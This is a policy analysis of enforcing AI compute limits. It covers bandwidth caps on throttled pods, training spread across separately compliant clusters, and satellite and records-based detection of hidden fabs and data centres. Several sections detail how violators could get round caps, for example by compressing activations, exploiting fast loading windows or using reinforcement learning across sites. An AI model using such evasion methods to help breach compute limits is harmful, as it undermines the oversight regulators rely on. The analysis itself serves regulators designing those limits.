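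Two corrections increase the estimated slowdown, which favours the regulator. First, a pod in the middle of the pipeline has to send activations forward and error signals back, and both count towards its outgoing limit, so the slowdown doubles to about 32. Second, the 100-fold compression is speculative. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a later design for throttled pods, cites experiments that compressed activations to between 2 and 4 bits per number, but those experiments adjusted existing models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and did not train a large one from scratch. With 2-bit numbers, the slowdown would be about 400.

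The margin is smaller than for whole copies because the pods send activations instead of gradients. A full set of gradients is as large as the model, whereas an activation is a few thousand numbers per token. For Llama, the two-way traffic in activations is about 31,000 times the size of the tokens, compared with 1.5 million times for gradients. For a model with a width of 5,000, the activation ratio falls to about 9,400. The model's designer chooses the width, so a cap set for ordinary models would give violators a reason to build narrow ones.

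### Loading a model through the cap

A legitimate operator also has to get the model into the pod. Through a cap of 125 KB/s, this takes

loading time = 810 GB / 125 KB/s = 6.5 million seconds, or 75 days.

Scher and Thiergart therefore propose turning the switch to its fast setting from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours, and leave the details to later work. Without further safeguards, these fast periods would allow more data to pass between groups of chips than the throttled periods do.

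Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* notes that a 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB per second. At that rate, the model would load in about 16 seconds. If the window stayed open for an hour every two days, the pods could train together at full speed for one forty-eighth of the time, so the slowdown would be at most 48 times, however strict the cap was otherwise. Any window longer than 29 minutes would by itself bring the slowdown below 100 times. Even a 16-second window lets through 810 GB every two days, which averages 4.7 MB/s, or 37 times the cap.

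*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) points out that loading a model, unlike training, moves data in only one direction. An auditor could use this difference by opening the fast link only for incoming data, but that would not be enough to prevent training across pods. A pod could send 8.1 GB of compressed updates out through the slow link in 18 hours. A computer elsewhere could combine the updates from many pods, and each pod could collect the new version of the model the next time the fast link opened.

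The auditor therefore needs to know what is coming in. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest placing the model on a server that the auditor trusts, checking there that the transfer is allowed, and then sending it on to the pod. The auditor could also compute a hash of the data as it passes and compare it with the hash of an approved model. When Amodo Design tested the speed of such equipment, an ordinary 32-core server processor kept up with a 400 Gb/s link when the data came in large packets, which are normal for this kind of transfer, but a specialised network processor reached only about 162 Gb/s. A server for every link would be expensive, but if pods took turns to load their models, a few servers could cover many pods.

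A matching hash shows that the file is the one the operator declared, but not how the operator made it. Developers often release new versions and adapt models for individual customers, so the auditor would need a rule for approving new and adapted models. Keeping several approved models on drives inside the pod would reduce the number of windows. Lucid Computing warns that a violator could also use undeclared storage to hold part of a model in training, and recommends that inspectors count the drives.

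### Whether 1 Mb/s still permits normal service

The cap of 125 KB/s is only about 50% higher than the 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated for text. They based that figure on 2024 hardware and a model that uses all of its parameters for every token. Many newer models run on faster chips and are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin redo the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Measurements published in 2026 by the research firm SemiAnalysis put its throughput at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At 2 bytes per token, a pod of 72 chips needs

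72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.4 MB/s, or about 12 Mb/s.

Lucid Computing assumes a larger model of 6 trillion parameters, its guess at the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. It calculates that one rack of 72 GB200 chips could read 450,000 tokens per second and write 100,000. The input alone comes to 1.8 MB/s if sent as plain text at 4 bytes per token. Encryption, formatting and repeated transmissions could raise that to 5 or 6 MB/s.

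These figures assume a pod running at full capacity, but most pods run below that. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, estimates an average from Google's public figures. In late 2025, Google had computing power equal to about 3 million H100s and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. Spread evenly, that is about 6,000 tokens per second for every 100 H100s, or about 20 KB/s of text.

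| Source of the estimate | Pod | Tokens per second | Text traffic | Multiple of a 125 KB/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, average for Google | 100 H100 equivalents | 6,000 | 20 KB/s | 0.2 |
| Scher and Thiergart, Llama 3.1 405B at full load | 128 H100s | 40,000 | 85 KB/s | 0.7 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin, DeepSeek-R1 at full load | 72 recent chips | 720,000 | 1.4 MB/s | 12 |
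| Lucid Computing, 6-trillion-parameter model at full load, input only | 72 GB200s | 450,000 | 1.8 MB/s | 14 |

A cap of 1 Mb/s is therefore no longer enough for normal service on a busy modern pod. At 2 bytes per token, it would allow about 62,500 tokens per second, less than a tenth of what the DeepSeek pod could handle. The Google average is well under the cap, but it includes chips that were training models or idle, and it averages out the busiest hours. An operator limited to that average on every pod would need many more chips to serve the same customers.

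Compression might make the original cap workable. Scher and Thiergart think text could shrink to less than one bit per token, in which case 720,000 tokens per second would just fit. But compression that strong would probably need a language model at each end of the link, which would increase the computation needed for every request.

The alternative is to raise the cap, but that would slow training less. At 12 Mb/s, just enough for the DeepSeek pod, the reduced version of Llama's training would run about 9 times slower instead of 105. The slowdown would be somewhat greater with newer chips, which finish each batch sooner and so need more bandwidth to stay busy. The cap has to fit between the bandwidth needed for text and the bandwidth needed for training, so leaving more room for text weakens the limit on training. The gap between the two has narrowed since 2024.

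Lucid Computing recommends a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack, a thousand times the original figure. That is 125 MB/s, well above the 13.1 MB/s that Scher and Thiergart were trying to block, so a violator who achieved both 100-fold reductions could train a model of Llama's size without the cap slowing it down. Lucid Computing also relies on two other restrictions. Each pod would have only enough memory to run the largest permitted model, and a trusted router would send every request to a random pod, so that a pod could not easily pass activations to a chosen partner.

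The brief estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model, ten times the permitted size, would then take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as normal, a figure produced by an AI research tool. The figure falls to as little as 25 times if the operator can choose which pods sit behind which router. Lucid Computing does not claim to prevent the training of models small enough to fit in one pod. The design could stop a developer from moving far beyond today's largest models, but it would poorly suit a rule meant to prevent all large training runs.

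### Images, long conversations and cached state

Text takes up much less data than images, audio or video, and Scher and Thiergart worried that a strict cap would rule out models that generate those. They suggested limiting most pods to text and supervising a few others more closely. They also suggested the option of capping only the data that leaves a pod, so that users could still send in pictures and get text back. A violator could then send in large amounts of data, such as the combined updates from other pods, so the auditor would need another way to check incoming data.

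Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic from generating images and video on a cluster of four older A100 chips. At one request every two seconds, images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels produced peaks of about 700 KB/s. Video produced less traffic because each five-second clip took much longer to compute. Both stayed below the 1 MB/s limit the researchers were testing, but the image peaks were more than five times the original cap. A pod of 128 chips making images at the same rate per chip could peak at over 20 MB/s. The experiment is good evidence that video needs less bandwidth than its file size suggests, but weak evidence that a full pod could generate images under a strict cap.

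Incoming images may be the bigger problem. Lucid Computing estimates that images take 50 to 150 bytes per token the model reads, compared with about 4 for text, and that a rack busy with images could take in 30 to 60 MB/s. This is the main reason Lucid's cap is so high. A regulator could keep a low cap for text and license separate pods for images, but would then have to ensure that nobody used the image pods for training.

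Long conversations can also block other users from sending data over the link. A prompt of one million tokens is about 2 MB at 17 bits per token, so it would fill a 1 Mb/s link for 17 seconds. Coding assistants and other AI agents make this worse because they send a long history back to the model with every step.

To avoid reading the whole history again each time, providers store the model's intermediate results for a conversation, usually called the key-value cache. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores two sets of values in each of its 126 layers, with 8 × 128 numbers in each set:

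cache per token = 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.5 MB.

A 100,000-token conversation has a cache of about 52 GB. Moving it to another pod under the cap would take almost five days, while moving the text itself would take less than two seconds. Some newer models store much less per token, but even a cache a tenth this size would take about half a day.

An operator could work within this limit by keeping each conversation in one pod, or by having a new pod reread the text. Some providers use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, and they would have to put both groups in the same pod. Lucid Computing's random router rules out keeping a conversation in one pod, because it may send a user's next message to any pod. The company's estimate of 450,000 input tokens per second already allows for the repeated text, but much of the pod's work would then be rereading the same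 conversations.

Lucid Computing would also move web searches, code execution and other tools out of the pod. The model would send a short request to a separate machine, which would carry out the task and return the result as a new prompt. According to the brief, ordinary text services would change only modestly, but researchers who debug models interactively or need direct access to large data sets would face more disruption.

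### What engineers have built since 2024

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of throttled pods as "High" and put the development time at under two years. Like their estimate for fab inspections, this one assumed strong political support, so the lack of a deployed system two years later does not show that the estimate was wrong. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues similarly gave a "High" rating for technological readiness to a group of data-centre-level restrictions that included interconnect limits and off-switches.

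Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran the fullest published test so far. Scher supervised the project, so it is not independent of the original proposal. The researchers connected two servers, each with two A100s, by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link and installed software that recorded the traffic between them. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a small mixture-of-experts model produced 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic, while answering questions in text produced about 10 KB/s. A training method that exchanges updates only once every 500 steps produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which still stood out clearly.

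The researchers propose raising an alarm when traffic stays above 1 MB/s or exceeds 2 GB in an hour. Loading a model would also set off the alarm, so the auditor would have to allow for that. Both thresholds suited a cluster of four chips. The researchers estimate that a 72-chip DeepSeek pod at full load would exceed both, sending more than 1 MB/s and about 5 GB in an hour.

The system would catch only careless violators, because a determined one could make the software report anything. The software also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could go unnoticed until they showed up in the hourly total. A hard cap in a separate device would slow every burst, even if no one measured it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design has built such a limiter, using programmable network processors to throttle individual trays of servers. Lucid Computing has so far published only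 a design, and plans to build a version for others to attack.

The "High" rating therefore seems fair for the throttle itself, since network equipment has been able to limit traffic for decades and engineers have now done it on AI servers. The rating looks generous for a complete system that could withstand a government. That would still require showing that no data escapes by radio or through a forgotten management port, that the high-speed window admits only approved models, and that the cap suits a full rack serving real customers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge the security problems and expect engineers to solve them, but the prototypes have not yet tested this.

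Changes in how developers train models could also weaken even a throttle that worked perfectly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary inference and pass easily through a cap designed for text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that a developer could use its throttled pods for the attempts and calculate the updates on a much smaller number of hidden chips. The developer would still have to get each new version of the model back into the pods, which a strict cap and a well-guarded window would slow. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers might also come to spend most of their computing power on generating synthetic training data, which a throttle would not restrict.

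## Training across several clusters that each obey the limit

A developer that may link no more than 1,000 chips could build a 1,000-chip cluster in each of ten cities and train one model on all of them over ordinary internet lines. Each cluster would pass a cable inspection, because the lines between cities are too slow to count as links under the cap. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together, and for that reason preferred tracking chips to looking for secret data centres. The effect of a cap on each cluster depends on how much a developer loses by training over slow connections, and engineers have since reduced that loss considerably.

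### How separate sites train one model

When several copies of a model train together, they usually exchange gradients after every step. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an article by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates how long this would take over a home internet connection. At an upload speed of 60 Mb/s, each exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

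Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the text. It trains its copy alone for a number of steps, H, and then works out how far each parameter has moved. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and begin the next round from the result. If the chips keep working while the data moves, each site needs

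bandwidth = parameters × bits per value / (H × seconds per step)

in each direction. In the Llama example from the previous section, exchanging gradients after every 6.2-second step took 131 GB/s. With 500 steps between exchanges, the same run would need 0.26 GB/s, or about 2 Gb/s, which a data centre can buy from a telecoms company.

The first demonstrations date from 2023. DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, trained models of up to 400 million parameters with 500 steps between exchanges, which cut the traffic 500-fold. CocktailSGD cut it 117-fold by shrinking each exchange instead, sending only some of the values and rounding them to fewer bits. It fine-tuned existing models of up to 20 billion parameters, a much shorter job than training from scratch.

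Later systems combine the two approaches and spread the traffic over time. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, points out that the original DiLoCo reduced the total traffic but not the peak, since each site sent all its changes at once. A newer version sends the model in pieces at different times, so a slower connection is enough.

### The largest runs so far

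*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest completed training run over the public internet, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and a blockchain system rewarded useful contributions. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, but no more than 20 contributed to any one round.

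In each round, the participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Each participant sent only the largest changes, rounded to 2 bits, which made the exchange 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits per value. Exchanging only once every 30 steps brought the total cut in traffic to a factor of about 4,400. Scher and Thiergart's calculation for pods assumed a 10,000-fold cut from 16-bit gradients, which looked speculative in 2024. Measured that way, the Covenant-72B run achieved a cut of about 2,200-fold, within a factor of five of their assumption.

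Lidin and colleagues report limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. But each upload was about 2 GB, which would take nearly two and a half minutes at 110 Mb/s, twice as long as the reported pause, so some connections were presumably faster. The average over a whole round doesn't depend on connection speed, and works out to about 12 Mb/s of uploads per participant.

Eight B200s perform about as well as 18 H100s, so every participant would have exceeded the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s. Those with only eight B200s would have complied with a cap of 20. The run used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, just under half the amount the treaty would ban and roughly an eightieth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

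Covenant-72B is a respectable but dated model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and the two models learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the slow connections. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) judges that users would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Earlier models trained over the internet did much worse. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 32.7%, and a checkpoint of the 40-billion-parameter Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

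*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across its own data centres in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In a separate comparison, models trained with the new system averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training. The most striking figures in Google's announcement come from simulations, including one in which the bandwidth needed between eight data centres fell from 198 Gb/s to 0.84 Gb/s. The simulations of hardware failures covered up to 2.4 million chips, but the physical experiments used only thousands.

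The failure tests also matter to a regulator because closing one site of a joint run would slow the run without stopping it. Google designed the system so that the remaining groups of chips keep training when one drops out, and the missing group can rejoin later.

A third project split the model itself among sites. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a model of 100 billion parameters spread over 48 single A100 chips in five US data centres. Each chip held a few layers and compressed its activations 64-fold before passing them to the next. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, and the chips spent a further 18% of the total time synchronising. Cruz's team stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, training on the trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B would have taken about three and a half years. The run shows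 that activations can be heavily compressed at the start of training, but it was too short to show how good the finished model would be.

| Run | Model | Hardware | Connections | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, completed | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion, completed | Up to 20 participants with at least 8 B200s each | Internet | Computing 94.5% of the time |
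| Google's regional run | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 Gb/s | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on such links |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion, stopped early | 48 single A100s in five data centres | About 0.9 Gb/s up, 1.3 Gb/s down | 65% of single-site speed while training |

### What a developer loses by spreading out

A chip that computes 94.5% of the time may still contribute less to training than it would in a single cluster, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and their average can be worse than any of them. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization*, a 2025 paper, measured this effect on a small language model. With two machines, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 34.1 with an exchange after every step to 35.4 with 128 steps between exchanges and 36.4 with 512. With four machines, exchanging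 every 128 steps gave slightly better results than exchanging after every step, so some of these differences may be chance.

Training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and that 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as one cluster to produce an equally good model. The second estimate extrapolates a trend far beyond the experiments it is based on.

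Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator from the published results to see what someone could train without exceeding the draft treaty's limit at any site. Rahman, who like Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that hardware worth $1.6 million could, within two years, break the treaty's ban on training above 10^24 operations. With connections of 100 Mb/s, a run of 10^25 operations would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster.

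The cost rises steeply after that. Reaching 10^26 operations would take $3.8 billion of hardware, over 2,000 times as much money for 100 times as much computing. The resulting model would only match one trained efficiently with about a fifth as many operations, because small sites cannot hold a suitably large model and must train a smaller one on far too much text. These figures are predictions, and nobody has attempted a run like the larger ones. They suggest that a strict limit on each site can make frontier training very expensive but would not enforce a low ceiling such as the treaty's.

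Epoch AI is sceptical that projects training models over the internet will reach the frontier this decade. In late 2025, the largest of these training runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional ones. The amount they used was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips to sustain that growth.

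That is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists and start-ups, but much less so about a large company or government that already owns the chips and only has to connect its sites. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can build more efficient data centres, but a cap on cluster size would remove that option.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The cap is even weaker against reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into a model's attempts at tasks. One group of chips, the trainer, updates the model. Other clusters download copies of it, attempt the tasks, and send back the text of each attempt with a score. These clusters never exchange gradients, and they can use a copy that is a few updates old, so the trainer does not have to wait for them.

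The largest published example of this over the internet, as of late 2025, is INTELLECT-2, for which the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a developer limited to 1,000 chips per cluster could train on 1,000 chips and generate attempts on another 4,000 in separate clusters.

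The number of operations alone would suggest a lower share, because learning from a piece of text takes more arithmetic than generating it. But generation is slow because the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. INTELLECT-2 also discarded groups in which every attempt scored the same, since they gave the model nothing to learn from, so it needed more attempts for each update.

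A site that generates answers receives far more data than it sends. INTELLECT-2 improved a model with 32 billion parameters, so each new version takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes up only about 21 KB at 17 bits per token. A limit on outgoing data would therefore hardly affect a generating site, but a limit on incoming data could slow it badly. Each new version would take almost six days to arrive through a 1 Mb/s cap, and less than nine minutes through the 1 Gb/s cap that Lucid Computing recommends.

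Generating synthetic data needs even less communication, because the generating model does not have to change. A hundred sites could each load the model once and together write a trillion tokens of training text. Sending that text to one place over a 1 Mb/s line from each site would take about two days, much less time than generating it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that much of the computing in a very large future run would go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are easier to spread over many sites than the initial training.

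Both methods need a capable model to start from. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an existing model, and a developer who generates a trillion tokens still has to train a model on them. A cap on cluster size therefore still somewhat limits the initial training of large new models, but it has much less effect on how far a developer can improve a model that it already has or can download.

### The replies and what they cost lawful users

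The most direct response is to lower the limit on cluster size, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests first capping the memory of clusters that escape monitoring, and lowering the size limit if that is not enough. A memory cap works well against runs like Covenant-72B, in which every site holds the whole model. It works less well against the method in Orion-100B, where a chip with 80 GB of memory needs room for only a few layers. But those chips must exchange activations throughout training, so they depend much more on fast connections. A memory cap would therefore be most useful together with a limit on traffic.

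A lower limit would subject more lawful users to registration and inspections. According to Barnett, the best open models take up about 1 TB. A hospital that ran one on its own server would already be close to the draft treaty's memory limit of 1,280 GB, and any large reduction in that limit would bring the hospital under monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to become more expensive as the limit falls, because more people would be able to break the rule.

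Consumer hardware makes it harder to decide what the rule should cover. Pluralis, a company working on training over the internet, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such cards out of their analysis, and a rule that included them would affect millions of people who bought them to play games. The Pluralis model is small, which is a good reason to leave these cards out for now.

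A regulator could instead cap the traffic leaving each site. At 1 Mb/s, a single Covenant-72B upload would take more than four hours, whereas a whole round normally takes 21 minutes. Raising the cap would quickly weaken it. Each Covenant participant uploaded an average of 12 Mb/s, which is about what a busy pod of 72 chips needs to answer questions in text, although a participant needed only eight chips.

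Most lawful sites also send out far more than text. A film studio sends finished video, a laboratory shares data with partners, and nearly everyone makes backups. A strict cap would force them to get permission for large transfers or keep their AI chips on a separate network. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns in data transfers, but thinks competent adversaries might defeat this. Customers would also have to accept their provider monitoring their connections for the government.

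Treating linked sites as one cluster addresses the problem more precisely. The November 2026 export rule already does this with its "linked data centers", and the draft treaty counts chips together if their owners network them to run workloads jointly. Under such a rule, the ten clusters of 1,000 chips would count as one cluster of 10,000 as soon as they began training one model.

The rule would mainly affect the largest lawful operators. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, according to *multicluster training*, a set of engineering notes. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect distant sites, because one location may not have enough electricity, cooling or space. A company that had spread its chips across sites for those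 reasons would have to use each site's chips separately or ask for an exemption.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for a run like Covenant-72B. No participant controlled the whole cluster, and most stayed only for part of the run. A regulator could hold the organiser responsible, since the organiser's software determined which contributions counted, but doing so would be difficult if the organiser were in a country outside the agreement.

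A limit on total computing power would cover a company with many sites whether or not it connected them, so the regulator would not have to prove that a joint training run had taken place. To spare cloud companies, the limit would have to apply to whoever uses the chips rather than to their owner. Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold, without seeing the customer's data or code. Competing providers would have to share customer records or report them to the regulator to catch a customer who used several of them.

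This is the strongest of the four replies when a company or government acts alone. It would miss a group of independent owners who each stayed under the limit, as Covenant's participants might have done. To cover such a group, the regulator would still need a rule on linked sites and evidence that the sites had worked together.

### Evidence of a joint run

Rahman warns that a regulator who found one site might still be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests using traffic records to detect developers who divide a run among several cloud providers to stay below a threshold. The records would show how much data each group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. This too would require providers to compare records. Ansari adds that programs that recognise training from a cluster's activity become less accurate when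 the work is spread over several providers.

Files stored at the sites could provide stronger evidence. In low-communication training, every site begins each round with the same parameters, so copies of the model saved at two sites at the start of each round should match. A long series of matching unpublished versions would be hard to explain innocently, though two sites might have the same published model for ordinary reasons. In reinforcement learning, an auditor would look for frequent deliveries of new model versions and for scored text sent back to the trainer. An ordinary AI service also sends new models to its data centres, but usually weeks or months apart. These tests are inferences from how the training methods work, and an auditor would need access to the stored files to use them.

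Other companies may hold part of the record. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Lidin and colleagues used the public blockchain to count the participants. Open projects leave this kind of trail because strangers must be able to join them. A private run would instead leave evidence in purchase orders for chips, electricity bills, network contracts and the memories of the staff at each site. Rahman recommends forensic accounting and whistleblowing alongside chip tracking, since one organisation may be paying for dozens of sites that look unrelated.

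## Finding undeclared factories and clusters

A government could open all its declared fabs and data centres to inspectors, pass every check, and still make or link forbidden chips somewhere else. The rule on linking chips would be much easier to break this way than the rule on making them. An advanced fab costs billions of dollars, takes years to build, and needs a constant supply of materials, parts and skilled people. A cluster of a few hundred chips needs a room, a power supply and chips that someone has already made.

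### Signs of an undeclared fab

Few companies make the machines a secret fab would need, so an auditor could list every machine they have sold to a country and ask to see each one. Repeated orders for a spare part that fits no declared machine would also be suspicious. But used equipment is harder to track. *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters report published in Daily Sabah, describes networks of intermediary companies that hide the real buyer, and banks that regularly auction older chip-making equipment. Auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025.

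Materials are harder to buy second-hand. According to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026), Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist (light-sensitive coating) used in immersion DUV lithography. A secret Chinese fab with immersion DUV machines would probably depend on imported photoresist, which is difficult to stockpile because it has a limited shelf life. The fab could still get some from a declared fab that ordered more than it needed. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare each declared fab's photoresist orders with the number of wafers it processed.

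Satellite images can show a large fab being built, and its electricity use is easy to detect because a big fab can draw 100 megawatts (MW) day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs alongside smelters, paper mills and chemical plants as heavy, steady users of power, so an auditor who saw from a utility's records that a factory was busy would still need other evidence to learn what it made.

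A violator might disguise a fab rather than hide it. In August 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, that Huawei was building fabs under other companies' names. The group said Huawei had acquired at least two existing plants and was building at least three more. In 2025, the Financial Times used satellite images to show that Huawei had quickly built several large facilities in Shenzhen, according to Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*. Such images show that a building exists, but an auditor would need company records or a visit to establish who controls it and which process it runs.

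The Reuters report also describes a project that stayed out of the news for years. Former ASML engineers built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, finishing it in early 2025. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor. Recruits worked under false names, and teams at Huawei, which coordinates the wider effort, did not know what other teams were doing. Reuters learned of the prototype from two people who knew about it and published the story in December 2025, about six years after the government programme began.

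The project had left some public traces. One research institute advertised uncapped salaries for lithography specialists with doctorates, and a team led by a former ASML scientist filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These traces suggested what China was working on but not where the machine was, though foreign intelligence services may have known more. The prototype had made no working chips when Reuters described it. The case is therefore evidence that a state can hide a large development project, but weaker evidence that it could hide a fab in full production, which would need far more deliveries and staff.

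### Lithography machines made in China

Records kept by ASML, Nikon and Canon don't cover machines that Chinese companies build themselves. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with no website, had begun producing immersion DUV machines, the type that Chinese fabs use for their most advanced chips. The report, carried in The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), put planned output at about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five planned for 2026 with ASML's 130 a year.

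Even a few machines could matter under a factory rule. Suppose one prints 100 wafers an hour, runs 70% of the time, and has to expose each wafer 50 times. It could process

100 × 8,760 × 0.7 / 50 ≈ 12,300 wafers a year.

If each wafer holds 63 H100-sized dies and only 20% of them work, the total is about 150,000 working dies. These figures are invented, and the fab would also need memory, a packaging plant and dozens of other kinds of machine. But the estimate suggests that a regulator could not ignore Chinese machines just because there are few of them.

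Foreign suppliers still have some useful records. TrendForce (2026) reports that some critical components come from Japan, so an auditor could use Aishengna's purchases of those parts to estimate how many machines it has built. Once Chinese suppliers replace the Japanese ones, the auditor will need access to Aishengna's own records or factory. The MATCH Act's limits on servicing could speed up this switch, because Chinese fabs would have more reason to buy machines that no foreign company services. finanzen.at's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that Congress could pass the bill in December 2026.

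EUV is further away. The Chinese government wants the Shenzhen prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate prototype of an EUV machine's light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its power as 15 watts, compared with about 250 in the ASML machines that first made chips in volume. The company promises a commercial product in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, and suspect that the announcements are partly meant to attract funding and weaken support for export controls. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, but Chinese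 engineers have a working product to copy.

### Satellites and the 10-megawatt limit

Data centres can be much smaller than fabs. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how small a data centre would have to be for outsiders to miss it. They concluded that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 10,000 H100s).

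Cooling equipment can reveal an undeclared data centre. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Smaller data centres use more ordinary equipment, so they are harder to spot this way.

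| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Data centres above this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units | Ordinary shops and offices | 10,000–30,000 |

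The 10 MW figure comes from one public experiment, a 2025 image classifier by Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four buildings are too few to establish a precise limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The limit is also on power rather than computing. At the efficiency of Meta's GB200 site, 10 MW would already run the equivalent of about 12,600 H100s, and newer chips will presumably raise that number.

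Electricity records would help find undeclared clusters in a country that shares them. A data centre draws nearly the same power at night as during the day, unlike most offices. But so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines, and US officials have identified 137 mining sites in the United States. An operator can also generate its own power and stay out of the utility's records.

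Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI to estimate how many chips outsiders can already locate. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It searched only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though ownership does not show where the chips are. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

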